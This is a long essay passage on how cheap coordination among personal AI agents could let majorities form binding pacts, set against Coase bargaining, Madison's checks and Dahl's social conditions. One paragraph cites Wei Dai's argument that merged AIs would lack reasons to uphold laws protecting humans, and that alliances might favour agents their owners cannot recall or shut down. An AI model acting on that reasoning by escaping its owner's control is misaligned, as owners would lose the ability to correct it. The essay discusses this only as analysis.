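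Still, software agents have better tools for binding each other than governments do. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), a theoretical study of binding agreements, notes that no outside mechanism can keep a sovereign state in a treaty it wants to leave. Software agents can put collateral in escrow, post a bond that they forfeit by leaving, or let a shared protocol carry out the agreement so that they don't have to rely on each other to do it.

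*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (Wei Dai, 2019) described a more radical possibility, in which two AIs with different utility functions merge into a single agent that pursues a combination of both. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome according to how much an agent wants it. After the merger, nobody would need to enforce the bargain, because no separate party would remain to break it. Wei Dai offered merging only as an example of why AIs might coordinate more easily than humans and on a larger scale.

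The economist Robin Hanson argued that humans will be reasonably safe among far more capable robots if the robots keep peace with each other through the same laws that protect human property. Wei Dai answered that AIs able to merge would not need laws among themselves, so they would have no reason of their own to maintain them. A majority bound by a pact would be in a similar position. Pluralists expect people to support everyone's rights because anyone may be the next victim, but members of a secure majority can stop worrying about that.

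Wei Dai also concluded that an AI that lets a human shut it down or change it could not merge with one that does not. Likewise, a personal agent whose owner can overrule it at any moment is a poor partner for a binding pact, because the owner may change their mind. If the strongest alliances accept only agents that their owners cannot recall, citizens will have to choose between controlling their agents and having powerful allies.

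Much of this may not apply to the agents people have now. Nobody knows how to extract a well-defined utility function from a language model, let alone combine two such functions. Some kinds of cheating may even be easier for software than for people, because a program can copy itself elsewhere and cannot be arrested. Deposits and automatic payments are more plausible in the near future, and they are enough to change the example of the three citizens.

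### A pact that neither side can leave

Suppose A and B agree to take 50 units each per vote for the next ten votes, and either one loses a large deposit if it votes for anything else. C's offer of 60 units no longer tempts A, because the extra ten units are worth less than the deposit, so the bidding stops. Over the ten votes, A and B receive 500 units each and C receives nothing. If the bidding had continued, each of the three could have expected about 333.

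Everyone's wishes and the voting rules are unchanged. C still has a vote and an excellent agent, but no potential partner is free to accept an offer from C.

How easily A and B could leave depends on who can end the agreement. If either may cancel it without penalty, C can start bidding again. If both must consent, C would have to offer both of them more than they have now, which is impossible because together they already take everything. *Does the grand coalition form?* recommends agreements that end only by unanimous consent, since they are at least as stable as the others in every case it examines. That is sensible advice for a group that includes everyone, but in an agreement between only A and B, the same rule keeps C out.

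The deposits have to be large. C could offer A up to 100 units for a single vote, so A's deposit must exceed 50. If C can also make binding promises, C could offer A nearly everything in all ten votes, and the deposit must then approach 500, as much as A will ever gain from the pact. Instead of making deposits, A and B might leave their winnings in escrow until the end. After five votes A would have 250 units in escrow, and could gain at most 250 more by switching to C for the remaining five than by staying. From then on the escrow would be enough to keep A in the pact, but in the early years the pact would need some other support.

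When a hundred citizens divide 100 units, a bare majority needs even larger deposits relative to its size, because the people outside it can offer the whole prize to a few defectors.

| Members of the pact | Units for each member | Defectors the others need | Deposit needed from each member |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 51 | 2.0 | 2 | 48 |
| 60 | 1.7 | 11 | 7.4 |
| 75 | 1.3 | 26 | 2.5 |

If a pact has 51 members, the 49 outsiders could offer two defectors as much as 50 units each. To deter defection, every member would have to put up a deposit of about 25 times what the pact pays them. A pact of 75 needs deposits of only about twice the payment, because the outsiders would have to split their offers among 26 people. Binding agreements therefore do not automatically produce the smallest possible majority. When deposits are expensive, the members of a pact have a reason to admit more people, which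 leaves fewer outsiders to exploit.

The secret ballot also makes these pacts hard to enforce. If a pact of 51 produces only 50 votes, the members know that somebody cheated but not who. They could agree to all lose their deposits when this happens, though many people would hesitate to sign on those terms. Pacts among legislators, who usually vote in public, would be much easier to enforce.

### Rulers who cannot promise to spare each other

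Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied the opposite case in "Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies" (2008), a model of politics in which nobody can make a binding promise not to turn on an ally later. Each person has some power, and any group with more than half of the ruling coalition's power can purge the others, who lose their power for good. The survivors divide the spoils, so everyone wants the smallest possible coalition that includes them.

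Suppose A is slightly stronger than B, and B is slightly stronger than C. A and B together could purge C, but A would then have more than half of the remaining power and could purge B. B refuses to help because it has no way to trust A not to do this. The weaker member of any other pair would refuse for the same reason, so all three stay.

The same reasoning works for larger coalitions whose members have nearly equal power:

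| Size of coalition | Who could purge the others? | Does it last? |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | nobody | yes |
| 2 | the stronger member | no |
| 3 | any two, but two would not last | yes |
| 4, 5 or 6 | three members, who would last | no |
| 7 | four or more, but none of those groups would last | yes |

A coalition lasts when every smaller group able to take it over would itself fall apart. The stable sizes are 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63 and so on, each equal to twice the previous size plus one. Seven rulers are safe together, but if an eighth joins them, seven of the eight can safely purge the other. The exact numbers depend on small differences in power. If everyone had the same power, two partners could not purge each other, and the stable sizes would be 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

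In a society of 100 people with nearly equal power, 51 could seize control, but their coalition would not last, because 31 of them could purge the other 20 and form a stable coalition of their own. People who might be among the 20 will not join, so the smallest coalition that can both win and last has 63 members. If members could sign a binding promise never to purge each other, a winning coalition of any size would be stable, and the 51 could rule without the other 12.

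This is a model of juntas and politburos, where the losers lose all their power, whereas losers in a democracy normally keep their votes. But in both cases, a binding agreement between A and B removes C's protection. Without one, C is safe among three citizens who keep their votes because A may leave B for a better offer, and safe in the junta because B fears what A will do later.

### What could still protect the excluded

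The people a majority threatens can also use agents to find each other, compare offers and watch for signs of a hostile pact. Madison saw the value of such defensive coordination. As Weiner recounts, he wrote to Thomas Jefferson in 1787 that a republic should have a "mean extent," because oppressive combinations form too easily in a very small country, while a "defensive concert" against bad rulers is too difficult in a very large one. In 1791 he welcomed better communication as favorable to liberty in countries that might be too large, and late in life he was pleased that steamboats and railroads had in effect made the Union smaller.

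The letter helps less than it seems to, because Madison had in mind a whole people resisting its government. The victims of a majority faction are outnumbered, and 49 people have only 49 votes however well they coordinate. Coordination gives them a good chance of stopping the pact before it is final, while they can still make competing offers. Afterwards they can protest, strike or leave, which may give them some bargaining power, but they can no longer win by finding two members of the majority who would accept a better offer.

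A more promising defense is to make the equal division binding before any two of the three citizens sign their own pact. Most people would surely prefer a guaranteed 333 units over ten votes to a one-in-three risk of getting nothing. The technology that lets A and B exclude C would also let all three commit to never excluding anyone.

But the equal pact has to come first, and the citizens must not know who would be left out. If A and B share a religion or have faster agents, they already know that they are the likely pair, and each can gain about 167 units by leaving C out. An agent that waits for everyone to sign also takes a risk, since the other two may be making a separate deal. Three citizens could perhaps solve this by signing at the same moment. A country would find this much harder, and its agents would need a strong reason to refuse the first exclusive pact they were offered.

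People seem to include each other more often than simple theory predicts. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had more than 2,000 people divide 12 points in groups of three. Any two players could decide the division by agreeing on a split and keeping to it for ten seconds, yet 57.8 percent of the agreements included all three. Players also switched partners less than in the tables of endless offers. When two players who both appeared as human formed the first coalition, it broke up only 13.4 percent of the time.

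But players were not treated equally even when they were included. The researchers labeled some players as AI, although every player was human. In mixed groups, these players earned about 18 percent less, and they received less even in deals that all three players accepted. Telling the others that the AI was acting for a human made little difference, and the gap did not clearly narrow over ten rounds with the same partners. When a player labeled as human faced one "human" and one "AI" and made a two-person deal, it was with the "human" 63 percent of the time. So a visible difference can affect who gets left out, which might make temporary exclusion lasting.

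The experiment cannot show whether real agents would be as generous as people. Research on coalitions among language models has only recently begun. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) notes that earlier work mostly covered two-player games. In its 2,400 trials, models sorted themselves into teams, and a prompt that led them through the choice step by step made the teams more stable. That task is more like staffing projects than dividing a country's money. Wyse and colleagues left coalitions of more than two players for later work. They found that on boards where only one player needed help, contracts with automatic payments raised the weaker player's score by 68 percent and did not significantly change the stronger player's. This result is encouraging, but the stronger player had no third party to sign with instead.

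Cross-cutting cleavages also make exclusive pacts less attractive. If A agrees with B about money but with C about religion, A could lose more than it gains by promising to vote with B on everything. A would probably sign a narrower pact that covers only money. C would still be poor, but could win on religion, and might trade its vote on that issue for something else. The pluralists' argument is stronger here than it is for cycles, because this protection depends on what A wants and would remain even if pacts were perfectly enforced.

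A last objection comes from the researcher Matthew Barnett, who argues against the idea that AIs will suddenly merge into one agent. He says the ability to coordinate is a matter of degree and will probably improve little by little. Power would then become concentrated gradually, so people would notice the harm and could respond before it became extreme. He also expects agents with different goals and amounts of power to keep using law and trade, which usually use fewer resources than fighting, even if some agents coordinate unusually well. Applied to politics, this suggests that exclusive pacts would appear first in places like homeowners' associations and city councils, where mistakes are easier to correct.

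Barnett is probably right that the ability will grow gradually, and the present state of agents supports him. But majority rule can turn a gradual change into an abrupt one. A pact that grows from 49 to 51 percent of the votes goes from being able to pass nothing by itself to being able to pass everything. Similarly, C can break A and B's pact for a single vote if each would lose 40 units by leaving, but not if each would lose 51. Enforcement might therefore improve slowly for years with little visible effect on national politics until the first large pact held. Its members would then have the votes to block any law against it.

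## The view that cheap coordination lets agents bargain for everyone

The difficulty of coordinating also held back the people Madison wanted to protect. Slow mail made it hard for debtors to unite against their creditors, but just as hard for creditors to get together and offer the debtors easier terms. People who hold the bargaining view think a society loses more from the deals that never happen than it would from the plots. They argue that an oppressive law usually harms its victims more than it benefits the winners, so some payment would nearly always leave both sides better off than the law would.

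Suppose a tariff earns sugar growers $1 million a year and costs ten million shoppers 30 cents each. The shoppers lose $3 million in total, so they could pay the growers $2 million to give up the tariff, and both sides would gain. But few shoppers will organize over 30 cents, a problem the economist Mancur Olson made famous. Holcombe (2018) describes how interest groups use politics to benefit themselves even when others lose more than the groups gain, while high transaction costs keep those others from bargaining. Transaction costs are the trouble and expense of finding the other parties, agreeing on terms and enforcing them. If agents could arrange the payment for less than a cent per shopper, the tariff would be much harder to maintain.

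### The Coase theorem

The theory behind this view comes from a 1960 article by the economist Ronald Coase, and George Stigler later named it the Coase theorem. *The empty core in the Coase theorem* (Guzzini and Palestrini, 2009) gives the usual version. Without transaction costs or other frictions, bargaining leads to an efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody could gain from a change without somebody else losing. The outcome is also the same whoever held the rights at the start.

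Suppose a factory's smoke does $50 of damage a month to each of its 20 neighbors, or $1,000 in all, and a filter that stops the smoke costs $600 a month. If the neighbors have a right to clean air, the factory will install the filter, because the neighbors would want at least $1,000 a month to put up with the smoke. If the factory has a right to pollute, the neighbors can still get the filter installed by offering the factory $800 a month. The factory then makes $200 a month on the deal, and each neighbor pays $40 to avoid $50 of damage.

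If the filter cost $1,400 instead, the smoke would continue whoever held the right. If the neighbors had a right to clean air, the factory would pay them between $1,000 and $1,400 to accept the smoke. Otherwise, the neighbors could not offer the factory enough to stop it.

With the $600 filter, the deal saves $400 a month. But if each neighbor has to spend $25 worth of time a month on meetings and chasing people who haven't paid, organizing costs $500, which is more than the deal saves. Some neighbors may also refuse to pay, hoping the others will. Agents could do the organizing for a few cents, and they could pledge $40 each on the condition that all 20 neighbors pledge. One refusal would then cancel the deal, so nobody could get clean air for free.

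The same reasoning applies to oppression. Suppose a majority would gain $600 by plundering a minority, and the minority would lose $1,000. The majority should accept $800 to leave the minority alone. The plunder does not happen, but the minority is still $800 poorer, and most people would call the payment extortion. The theorem concerns only efficiency, so a supporter of the bargaining view needs something else to rule out deals like this.

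### Krier's proposal

Seb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) applies Coase's reasoning to a society in which everyone has a capable AI agent. Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He thinks governments resort to blunt rules mainly because the people affected cannot find each other and agree on anything more precise.

In his proposal, each person has an agent that represents their preferences, such as tolerating loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays. The parents of a child with asthma would charge diesel trucks a fee to enter their street, and a delivery truck's agent would compare the fee with the cost of a detour. If a neighbor in labor needed the fastest route to the hospital, everyone's agents would drop the price to zero.

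Agents would also form temporary groups, which Krier calls "flash coalitions." If a factory wanted to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could immediately unite and name a single price for their consent. A billionaire who wanted to close a public beach for a party would have to make a public offer to everyone who would lose access.

To deal with people who demand absurdly high prices, Krier suggests that homeowners facing a developer form a bargaining club. Each owner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer, with the same payment for everyone. He argues that owners then have no reason to exaggerate, since a higher entry could make the deal fail and would not raise their own payment.

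This is true of most owners, but not of the one with the highest minimum. Suppose three owners would accept $10,000, $10,000 and $40,000, and the developer would pay up to $150,000 in total. If all three must agree and all get the same payment, each gets $40,000. The third owner could enter a minimum of $50,000 and get that instead. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a general result of this kind in 1983. When a buyer and a seller keep their valuations private, and neither can be sure that a worthwhile sale exists, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile sale without an outside subsidy. Faster negotiation does not solve this, because people still gain by hiding what they would accept.

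Krier proposes two more safeguards against people who block everything. A homeowner who claims a house is worth $10 million in order to stop a building would have to pay tax on that valuation. A coalition that vetoes a project would have to compensate the wider public for its losses, such as higher rents. These measures might well work, but neither is voluntary. Somebody has to impose the tax, and owners who must pay to use a veto no longer fully own the right to refuse.

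Krier would let willingness to pay settle commercial matters such as delivery routes, and would give each person an equal vote on community values. He does not draw the boundary clearly. He puts neighborhood character to an equal vote, yet in his example of an ugly new building, the developer has to find a price that every homeowner accepts. A homeowner who can be outvoted is in a much weaker position than one who can refuse the developer's offer.

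The state would remain as a "framework guarantor." It would enforce contracts, property, criminal law and constitutional rights, and forbid harms too large to price, such as the release of a deadly pathogen. Krier's answer to extortion relies on these rights, which the state enforces, rather than on the bargaining itself. A majority could not charge a minority for keeping its own land, because the majority would have no right to take that land.

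The proposal is far from current practice. In a 2026 interview, *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM* (Justified Posteriors), Krier called cheap negotiation at scale "a big assumption." He expected agents to reschedule people's meetings within a couple of years, but thought bargaining over noise would take longer because city councils would have to adopt it. The British research agency ARIA has taken up a similar vision. In its programme thesis, Obadia (2026) describes agents as "our faithful representatives" and argues that AI is already collapsing transaction costs.

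### New frictions

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to change markets by making it much cheaper to learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that people keep them. Because software does not run out of patience, an agent could start negotiating in January 2026 for a summer 2027 rental and hold many such negotiations at once.

Agents could also make practical some procedures that economists have long admired, such as the deferred acceptance algorithm, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. It can match workers with employers so that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. People must rank all their options, which is exhausting when there are thousands, but an agent could produce the ranking from a description of what its owner wants.

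But making action easier also causes problems. When every applicant can send a tailored letter to every employer, employers receive so many that they find it harder to pick the right person, and the market works worse even though each applicant behaves sensibly. Politics could suffer in the same way. A thousand letters to a city council would be much weaker evidence of public concern if agents wrote them than if a thousand people had cared enough to write themselves. A reader of Krier's essay on the Cosmos Institute blog made the related point that some transaction costs are useful because people reveal what they really want by accepting them. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to bring back some of these costs on purpose, for instance by charging for each post.

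Large-scale bargaining also requires proof that each agent acts for a different human. Otherwise, if a factory compensates 10,000 residents, one person with a thousand fake identities could claim payment a thousand times. The proof could be a digital government ID or an iris scan, and many people would have to adopt the same system.

Sellers may also respond to capable shopping agents by making their prices harder to compare. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but the differences largely persisted. Platforms may also steer users through the agents they supply, the same conflict of interest Azhar saw in Muse. Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether people would be better off overall.

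### Three firms that cannot settle

In 1981 the economists Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen raised the more basic objection that bargaining among three or more parties may never settle, even if it costs nothing. In their example, two factories, A and B, pollute a laundry, C, and the law does not make them pay for the damage.

| Firms that cooperate | Joint profit |
|---|---:|
| A alone | $3,000 |
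| B alone | $8,000 |
| C alone | $24,000 |
| A and B | $15,000 |
| A and C | $31,000 |
| B and C | $36,000 |
| A, B and C | $40,000 |

The firms together earn the most if both factories close and the laundry pays their owners out of its $40,000. But any two firms will leave this agreement if they can earn more as a pair. To prevent that, A and B must receive at least $15,000 between them, A and C at least $31,000, and B and C at least $36,000. These amounts add up to $82,000, which counts each firm's share twice, as in the example of three citizens dividing 100 units. The three shares must therefore total at least $41,000. Only $40,000 is available, so the core is empty and some pair can always do better by leaving.

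Suppose the firms start with $4,750 for A, $9,750 for B and $25,500 for C. B and C can leave together and take $10,000 and $26,000. That puts A back at $3,000, but A can offer B $10,500 and keep $4,500. C then has $24,000, but can offer A $5,500 and keep $25,500. That puts B back at $8,000, so B offers C $26,000 and keeps $10,000, and the cycle starts again.

The bargaining would settle if the factories were liable for the damage. As Guzzini and Palestrini explain, the smoke costs the laundry $16,000, and the factories could offer at most $15,000 for permission to pollute, so the laundry would refuse and earn $40,000. The starting rights therefore determine whether a stable agreement exists, which contradicts the Coase theorem.

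Coase (1981), in *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*, accepted the arithmetic but expected a different result. He calculated that if the pairs kept replacing each other, profits would average about $4,333 for A, $9,333 for B and $25,333 for C. All three would do better under the original agreement, so they would want to make it binding. A factory that reopened might owe the laundry $10,000 per period, and a laundry that made a separate deal with one factory might owe the other $20,000, penalties far larger than the gains from leaving.

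This is a good reply, but penalties would bind B and C just as well if those two signed a pact first. Such a pact would do less harm here than in a vote over a fixed sum. B and C would still want A to join, because the total rises from $39,000 to $40,000 when A's factory closes too. They might offer A only $3,100 instead of $4,750, but A would still be better off joining than staying out. Guzzini and Palestrini reach a similar result when firms that break agreements lose their reputation instead of paying a fine. If the loss is large enough, a two-firm agreement leads to one that includes all three. By contrast, when A and B are dividing a fixed 100 units, C adds nothing to the total, so they have no reason to let C in.

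Coase also thought that a world without transaction costs deserved little study for its own sake, and compared the exercise to reading the future in a goose's entrails. Some transaction costs would help the three firms. If every agreement cost a flat $2,000, however many firms signed it, the three-way agreement could just hold, with $4,000 for A, $9,000 for B and $25,000 for C. No pair could then do better by leaving, because the two firms would have to pay the whole $2,000 themselves. If costs instead rose steeply with each additional signature, they would make the three-way agreement even less stable. Agents that reduced every transaction cost to zero would remove the flat costs that help the agreement hold as well as the rising costs that weaken it.

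### Promises from people in power

Private firms can rely on a court to enforce Coase's penalties, but nobody can rely on one to enforce a bargain with whoever controls the courts. Daron Acemoglu examined this problem in "Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?" (2003). If the Coase theorem held in politics, rulers and citizens would choose the policies that made society richest and bargain over how to share the proceeds. Acemoglu argued that they often don't because people with power cannot make binding promises about how they will use it later.

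Suppose a ruler takes $30 million a year from an economy that produces $100 million. A reform would raise production to $150 million, but the ruler would lose his position. The citizens could offer him $50 million a year to step down, and everyone would gain. But once he has stepped down, he cannot make them pay. He could instead offer to stay in office, allow the reform and take no more than $50 million, but after people have invested in new businesses he can take whatever he likes. Neither side can trust the other, so the reform does not happen.

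A majority has much the same problem as the ruler. If a minority pays it $800 to drop an oppressive law, the majority can demand another $800 next year, or keep the money and pass the law anyway. Putting the money in escrow helps only until the majority passes a law that releases it. But the majority can also use its control over the law to enforce agreements among its own members. Political power may therefore make it easier for A and B to bind themselves to each other than to C.

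Experimental evidence supports the emphasis on commitment. *The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory test in which groups reached better outcomes when players had more ways to commit themselves. This held even when some players could commit more than others, and when players had to redistribute power to use the commitments.

Krier acknowledges Acemoglu's problem and hopes that agents can reduce it. If agents publicly record what things are worth and who agreed to what, officials will find it harder to steal without political damage. He would also automate audits, the monitoring of public spending and the search for signs that an industry has captured its regulator. These measures would probably work against corrupt officials, who need secrecy, but they would do less against a majority faction, which can take what it wants openly and by lawful vote.

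### Who has to pay whom

Bargaining has to start from an agreed set of rights, and who holds those rights at the start can matter more than negotiating skill. In the factory example, the air ends up clean either way, but if the right belongs to the neighbors, they are $800 a month better off and the factory is $800 worse off. Krier told Justified Posteriors that an 11 p.m. curfew could mark when a right changes hands. Before 11, neighbors who want quiet would pay the host of a party to turn the music down, and after 11 the host would have to pay them to keep it loud.

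Who initially owns a right can also change the outcome itself. Krier gives the example of a poor farmer who needs cash and sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory. If the factory had owned the rights from the start, the farmer could not have afforded to buy them. Subsidized agents, which Krier supports, would help poor people negotiate but would not give them more money to bid with. People also tend to demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. Krier leaves open whether an agent should correct for this effect or respect it.

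He would begin with the rights that people already have under existing law and leave any changes to democratic politics. This is sensible, since the alternative is for somebody to assign every right from scratch. But it leaves the most valuable decisions to a vote. A majority that wants a minority's money can vote itself a new right, such as the right to make noise at any hour, and then charge the minority for quiet. Easier bargaining could make this tactic more tempting, because a right is worth more when its owner can easily sell it.

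### Majority rule and the owner's consent

Most of Krier's examples give each person a right to refuse, while Madison worried about decisions that need only a majority. Suppose a project would be worth $10 each to 51 residents of a town and would cost the other 49 residents $20 each. If everyone who stands to lose must consent, the supporters would have to offer at least $980 in compensation for a project worth $510 to them, so they will drop it. If a majority is enough, they can approve it without compensating anyone.

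Under majority rule, the opponents would have to pay two of the 51 to defect, and a binding pact among the 51 could prevent that. If the opponents had a right to refuse, they could block the majority without money or clever agents.

The same difference explains why the firms in Aivazian and Callen's example are safer than the three citizens dividing 100 units. Whatever the other two firms do, firm A can keep its factory and earn $3,000. The citizen outside a majority pact gets nothing, because the majority decides how to divide all the money.

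Requiring consent creates its own problem, because one person can block a project that could benefit everyone. If a project is worth $10 to each of 99 people and costs one person $20, everyone would gain if the 99 paid that person $30. But the person can hold out for almost $990, and the project may fail while they argue. Krier concedes that better coordination might allow minorities to hold majorities hostage, and he leaves the solution to future institutional design.

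James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that a voting rule requiring more people to agree reduces the harm that the winners can do to everyone else, but makes decisions slower and more difficult. If agents made agreement much easier, a society could require a larger majority, perhaps three-quarters instead of half, without making decisions too difficult. But people who benefit from the present rule would have little reason to accept the change.

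## The view that constitutional rules matter more than the mix of interests

If the rules required all three citizens to agree on how to divide the money, A and B would gain nothing by signing their pact against C. People who put constitutional rules first think politics generally works this way. Interests and ease of communication affect which coalitions form, but the rules determine what a coalition can do to everyone else.

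Suppose a hundred citizens live in ten districts of ten people. How the society makes decisions determines the size of the smallest group that can impose its will.

| Rule | Smallest group that can win |
|---|---:|
| Each district elects one representative, and six of the ten representatives decide | 36 |
| A majority of all citizens decides | 51 |
| Three-quarters of all citizens decide | 75 |
| Every citizen must consent | 100 |

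Under the first rule, six voters in each of six districts are enough. The citizens want the same things in every row, and the numbers would stay the same even if agents found allies instantly. A right that no vote can override protects people even better. A court that enforced property rights could have protected the land that 90 people agreed to take from the other ten.

### Divided powers in Federalist No. 51

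In *The Federalist 51*, Madison (1788) says written boundaries are not enough to keep the legislature, the executive and the courts within their limits. He wants the officials of each branch to have the means and the personal motives to resist the others: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." Officials should have little say in choosing the members of other branches or setting their pay. Because the legislature is strongest in a republic, he would split it into two houses, elected in different ways and connected as little as possible. Dividing power between the states and the national government adds a "double security."

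Madison offers checks and balances mainly as a defense against rulers. He sees only two ways to protect one part of society from another. One is a power independent of the majority, such as a hereditary king, but a king may side with the majority or turn against everyone. The other is a society with so many kinds of citizens that an unjust majority is unlikely to form. Even in Federalist No. 51, the most famous essay on checks and balances, Madison relies mostly on this second method to protect minorities. Anyone who thinks constitutional rules matter more than the mix of interests has to go further than he did.

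This view has some further support, because winning two houses and the presidency is harder for a majority than winning a single vote. But parties already connect the branches that Madison wanted to keep apart. The law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in 2006 that the branches compete when different parties hold them and mostly cooperate when one party holds them all.

Agents could connect them more precisely. Suppose the hundred citizens add a second house, and each of its ten districts contains one voter from every district of the first. Pick any six districts of each house. The 36 citizens who live in a chosen district of both houses are a majority in all twelve districts, so a pact among them controls both houses. Without agents, hardly anyone could identify the right 36 people and sign them up. A president elected by everyone would raise the number needed to 51 but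 no higher, since the 36 and any 15 others could win all three contests. Staggered terms would force the pact to last through several elections, but large enough deposits could ensure that it did.

Divided powers therefore work partly because coordination is difficult, and agents would remove that difficulty. A requirement of 75 votes and a right enforced by courts do not depend on it. But such a right needs judges who can defy the majority, which reintroduces a version of the independent power that Madison thought a minority could not count on. He expected permanent tenure to make judges independent of whoever appointed them, but tenure does not guarantee that they will side with the minority.

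### Dahl's objection

Dahl argued in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* that without certain social conditions, no constitution can keep a republic free of tyranny. In his notes on the book, the political scientist Adam Brown calls this "anti-institutional claim" the heart of it. Dahl thought Americans since Madison had credited the constitution with restraining majorities and had neglected the social checks that matter more.

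American history strongly supports him. The Fifteenth Amendment has prohibited states from denying anyone the vote because of race since it was ratified in 1870, yet the South excluded Black voters anyway. The amendment's text did not change between 1900 and 1965, when Congress passed the Voting Rights Act, but by 1965 enough people with power were willing to enforce it.

But Dahl's social checks may not survive personal agents either. Krouse (1982) explains in *Polyarchy & Participation* that Dahl's early theory required broad agreement on democratic norms and some political activity, though not too much. Dahl believed that politically active people supported those norms most strongly, while many of the inactive had authoritarian leanings, and he feared mass participation would bring them into politics. Agents could make everyone politically active with almost no effort. If the early Dahl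 was right about the inactive, part of what he called a social check was really inertia, an obstacle to political action much like the bad roads of Madison's day. Krouse adds that Dahl later came to favor much wider participation.

In *James Madison: Republican or Democrat?* (2005), Dahl also rejected Madison's claim that a large population reduces the danger of faction, writing that experience contradicts it. He criticized Madison for supporting the clause that gave slave states extra representatives by counting three-fifths of their slaves. Such a clause is a serious problem for anyone who trusts constitutional protections, because the minorities that secure them are often powerful enough to help write the constitution. A three-quarters rule lets 26 people out of 100 block a new unjust law, but it also lets them block the repeal of an existing one.

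According to Democracy Paradox's *Robert Dahl* (2019), Dahl's later writing justifies majority rule only as a means to political equality. On this view every veto needs a special defense, since it gives some citizens more weight than others. The defense seems strong for a veto that protects the right to vote, since people who lose that right cannot use later elections to recover it, but it is much weaker for a veto over taxes.

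### Power-sharing without cross-cutting cleavages

The political scientist Arend Lijphart challenged the pluralists on different grounds. In *Democracy in Plural Societies* (1977), he argued that even deeply divided countries can be stable democracies if the leaders of their main groups share power. He described four arrangements that make this possible. The groups govern together in a broad coalition, each can veto decisions that threaten its vital interests, they receive public jobs and money in proportion to their numbers, and each runs its own affairs, such as schooling.

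His leading example was the Netherlands, where Catholics, Protestants, socialists and liberals had separate newspapers, unions and clubs for much of the twentieth century. Their leaders settled the main disputes in 1917 by agreeing on equal public funding for religious schools, votes for all men and proportional representation. In the reinforcing society of 60 Catholic workers and 40 Protestant owners, similar arrangements would give the owners some ministers, their own schools and a veto over confiscatory taxes. The owners would no longer lose everything, even though the cleavages would be the same as before.

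The Dutch case only partly separates the effect of the rules from that of the mix of interests. No group had a majority, so each needed partners, and the religious parties included both workers and employers. Cyprus was a harder test. Its 1960 constitution gave Turkish Cypriots, who were less than a fifth of the population, 30 percent of the seats in parliament and vetoes over important matters. Greek Cypriot leaders considered this unfair and tried to change it, and the arrangement collapsed in violence within four years. A group with a large majority has less reason to keep such a bargain, which is close to what Dahl would have predicted.

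Power-sharing also relies on leaders who can make concessions and persuade their followers to accept them. A Dutch Catholic in 1917 could not easily have negotiated a separate deal, but if every citizen's agent can do so, leaders may be unable to deliver the votes they promised. Binding agreements between the groups could help, but only if individual members cannot opt out of them.

### Three factions and two issues

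The effect of a rule may depend on whether a society's cleavages cross-cut. *Crosscutting Cleavages and Political Conflict*, an unfinished working paper by Gordon, Landa and Le Bihan (2015), models three equally large factions that must decide two issues. Any two factions can make a binding agreement to set policy halfway between their positions, and each prefers a partner whose views are close to its own. The paper compares a government in which one coalition decides both issues with one in which a different coalition can form on each.

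Suppose the issues are a tax and school funding, each measured from 0 (none) to 1 (the full amount). Faction A wants neither, B wants both in full, and C wants full school funding but no tax.

| Who decides | Tax | School funding |
|---|---:|---:|
| A and C decide both issues | 0 | 0.5 |
| A and C decide the tax, B and C decide the schools | 0 | 1 |

If A and C decide both issues together, B loses on the tax and gets only half the school money. B gets all the school money if the factions decide each issue separately, and A still gets its way on the tax. C could equally well have joined B to decide both issues, and then A, rather than B, would have gained from separate decisions.

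But if the same two factions are closest on both issues, the same pair wins both votes even when the decisions are separated. In the reinforcing society, the 60 Catholic workers win whether the tax and the schools are on one ballot or two. Separating decisions therefore protects people only where the cleavages already cross-cut, so it cannot replace the mix of interests.

Cross-cutting cleavages are not reliable on their own either. Suppose one coalition decides both issues. A is at 0 on both, B is at 1 on both, and C, whose views are more extreme, is at –2 on the first and 2 on the second. A and B form the coalition and set both policies at 0.5.

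| C's positions | Whom C agrees with | Distance from C to the policy |
|---|---|---:|
| –2 and 2 | nobody | 2.9 |
| –2 and 1 | B on the second issue | 2.5 |
| 0 and 4 | A on the first issue | 3.5 |

Either change makes the cleavages more cross-cutting by a common measure, the number of pairs that agree on one issue and disagree on the other. But the last change leaves C worse off than at the start, because agreeing with A on one issue does not make up for being so far from everyone on the other. Gordon and colleagues find that when the factions disagree only mildly on average, making the cleavages more cross-cutting always helps the most dissatisfied faction, as long as the average disagreement stays the same. When the factions disagree strongly, it can help or hurt that faction.

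When one coalition decides everything, who is left out also depends on which issue matters more. In the 1830s and 1840s, economic questions divided American parties, and Southern Whigs could side with Democrats on slavery. By 1854 slavery had become the main issue and the Whig party was collapsing, and civil war followed seven years later. The Constitution's rules for dividing power stayed the same throughout. If the factions decide each issue separately, a change in which issue matters more does not affect who joins whom, though it may leave a faction with influence only on the less important issue.

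Separate decisions can even hurt the faction they are supposed to help. Suppose C is at 0.48 on the first issue and 3 on the second. If A and B act together, they set the first policy at 0.5, almost exactly what C wants. If the factions decide each issue separately, C joins A on the first issue and the policy becomes 0.24, which leaves C wishing it had stayed out of government. The loss is less than one percent of C's total distance from the policy, so this is a weak reason to avoid separate decisions.

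More seriously, the model does not let factions trade between issues that are decided separately, so they sometimes end up with policies that all three would agree to change. Agents would be good at finding such trades. But if agents can trade across issues, two factions can also sign a private pact covering both issues, and one coalition will again decide everything. To keep the decisions separate, a society would have to prevent some bargains or refuse to enforce them.

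### Constitutions for AI agents

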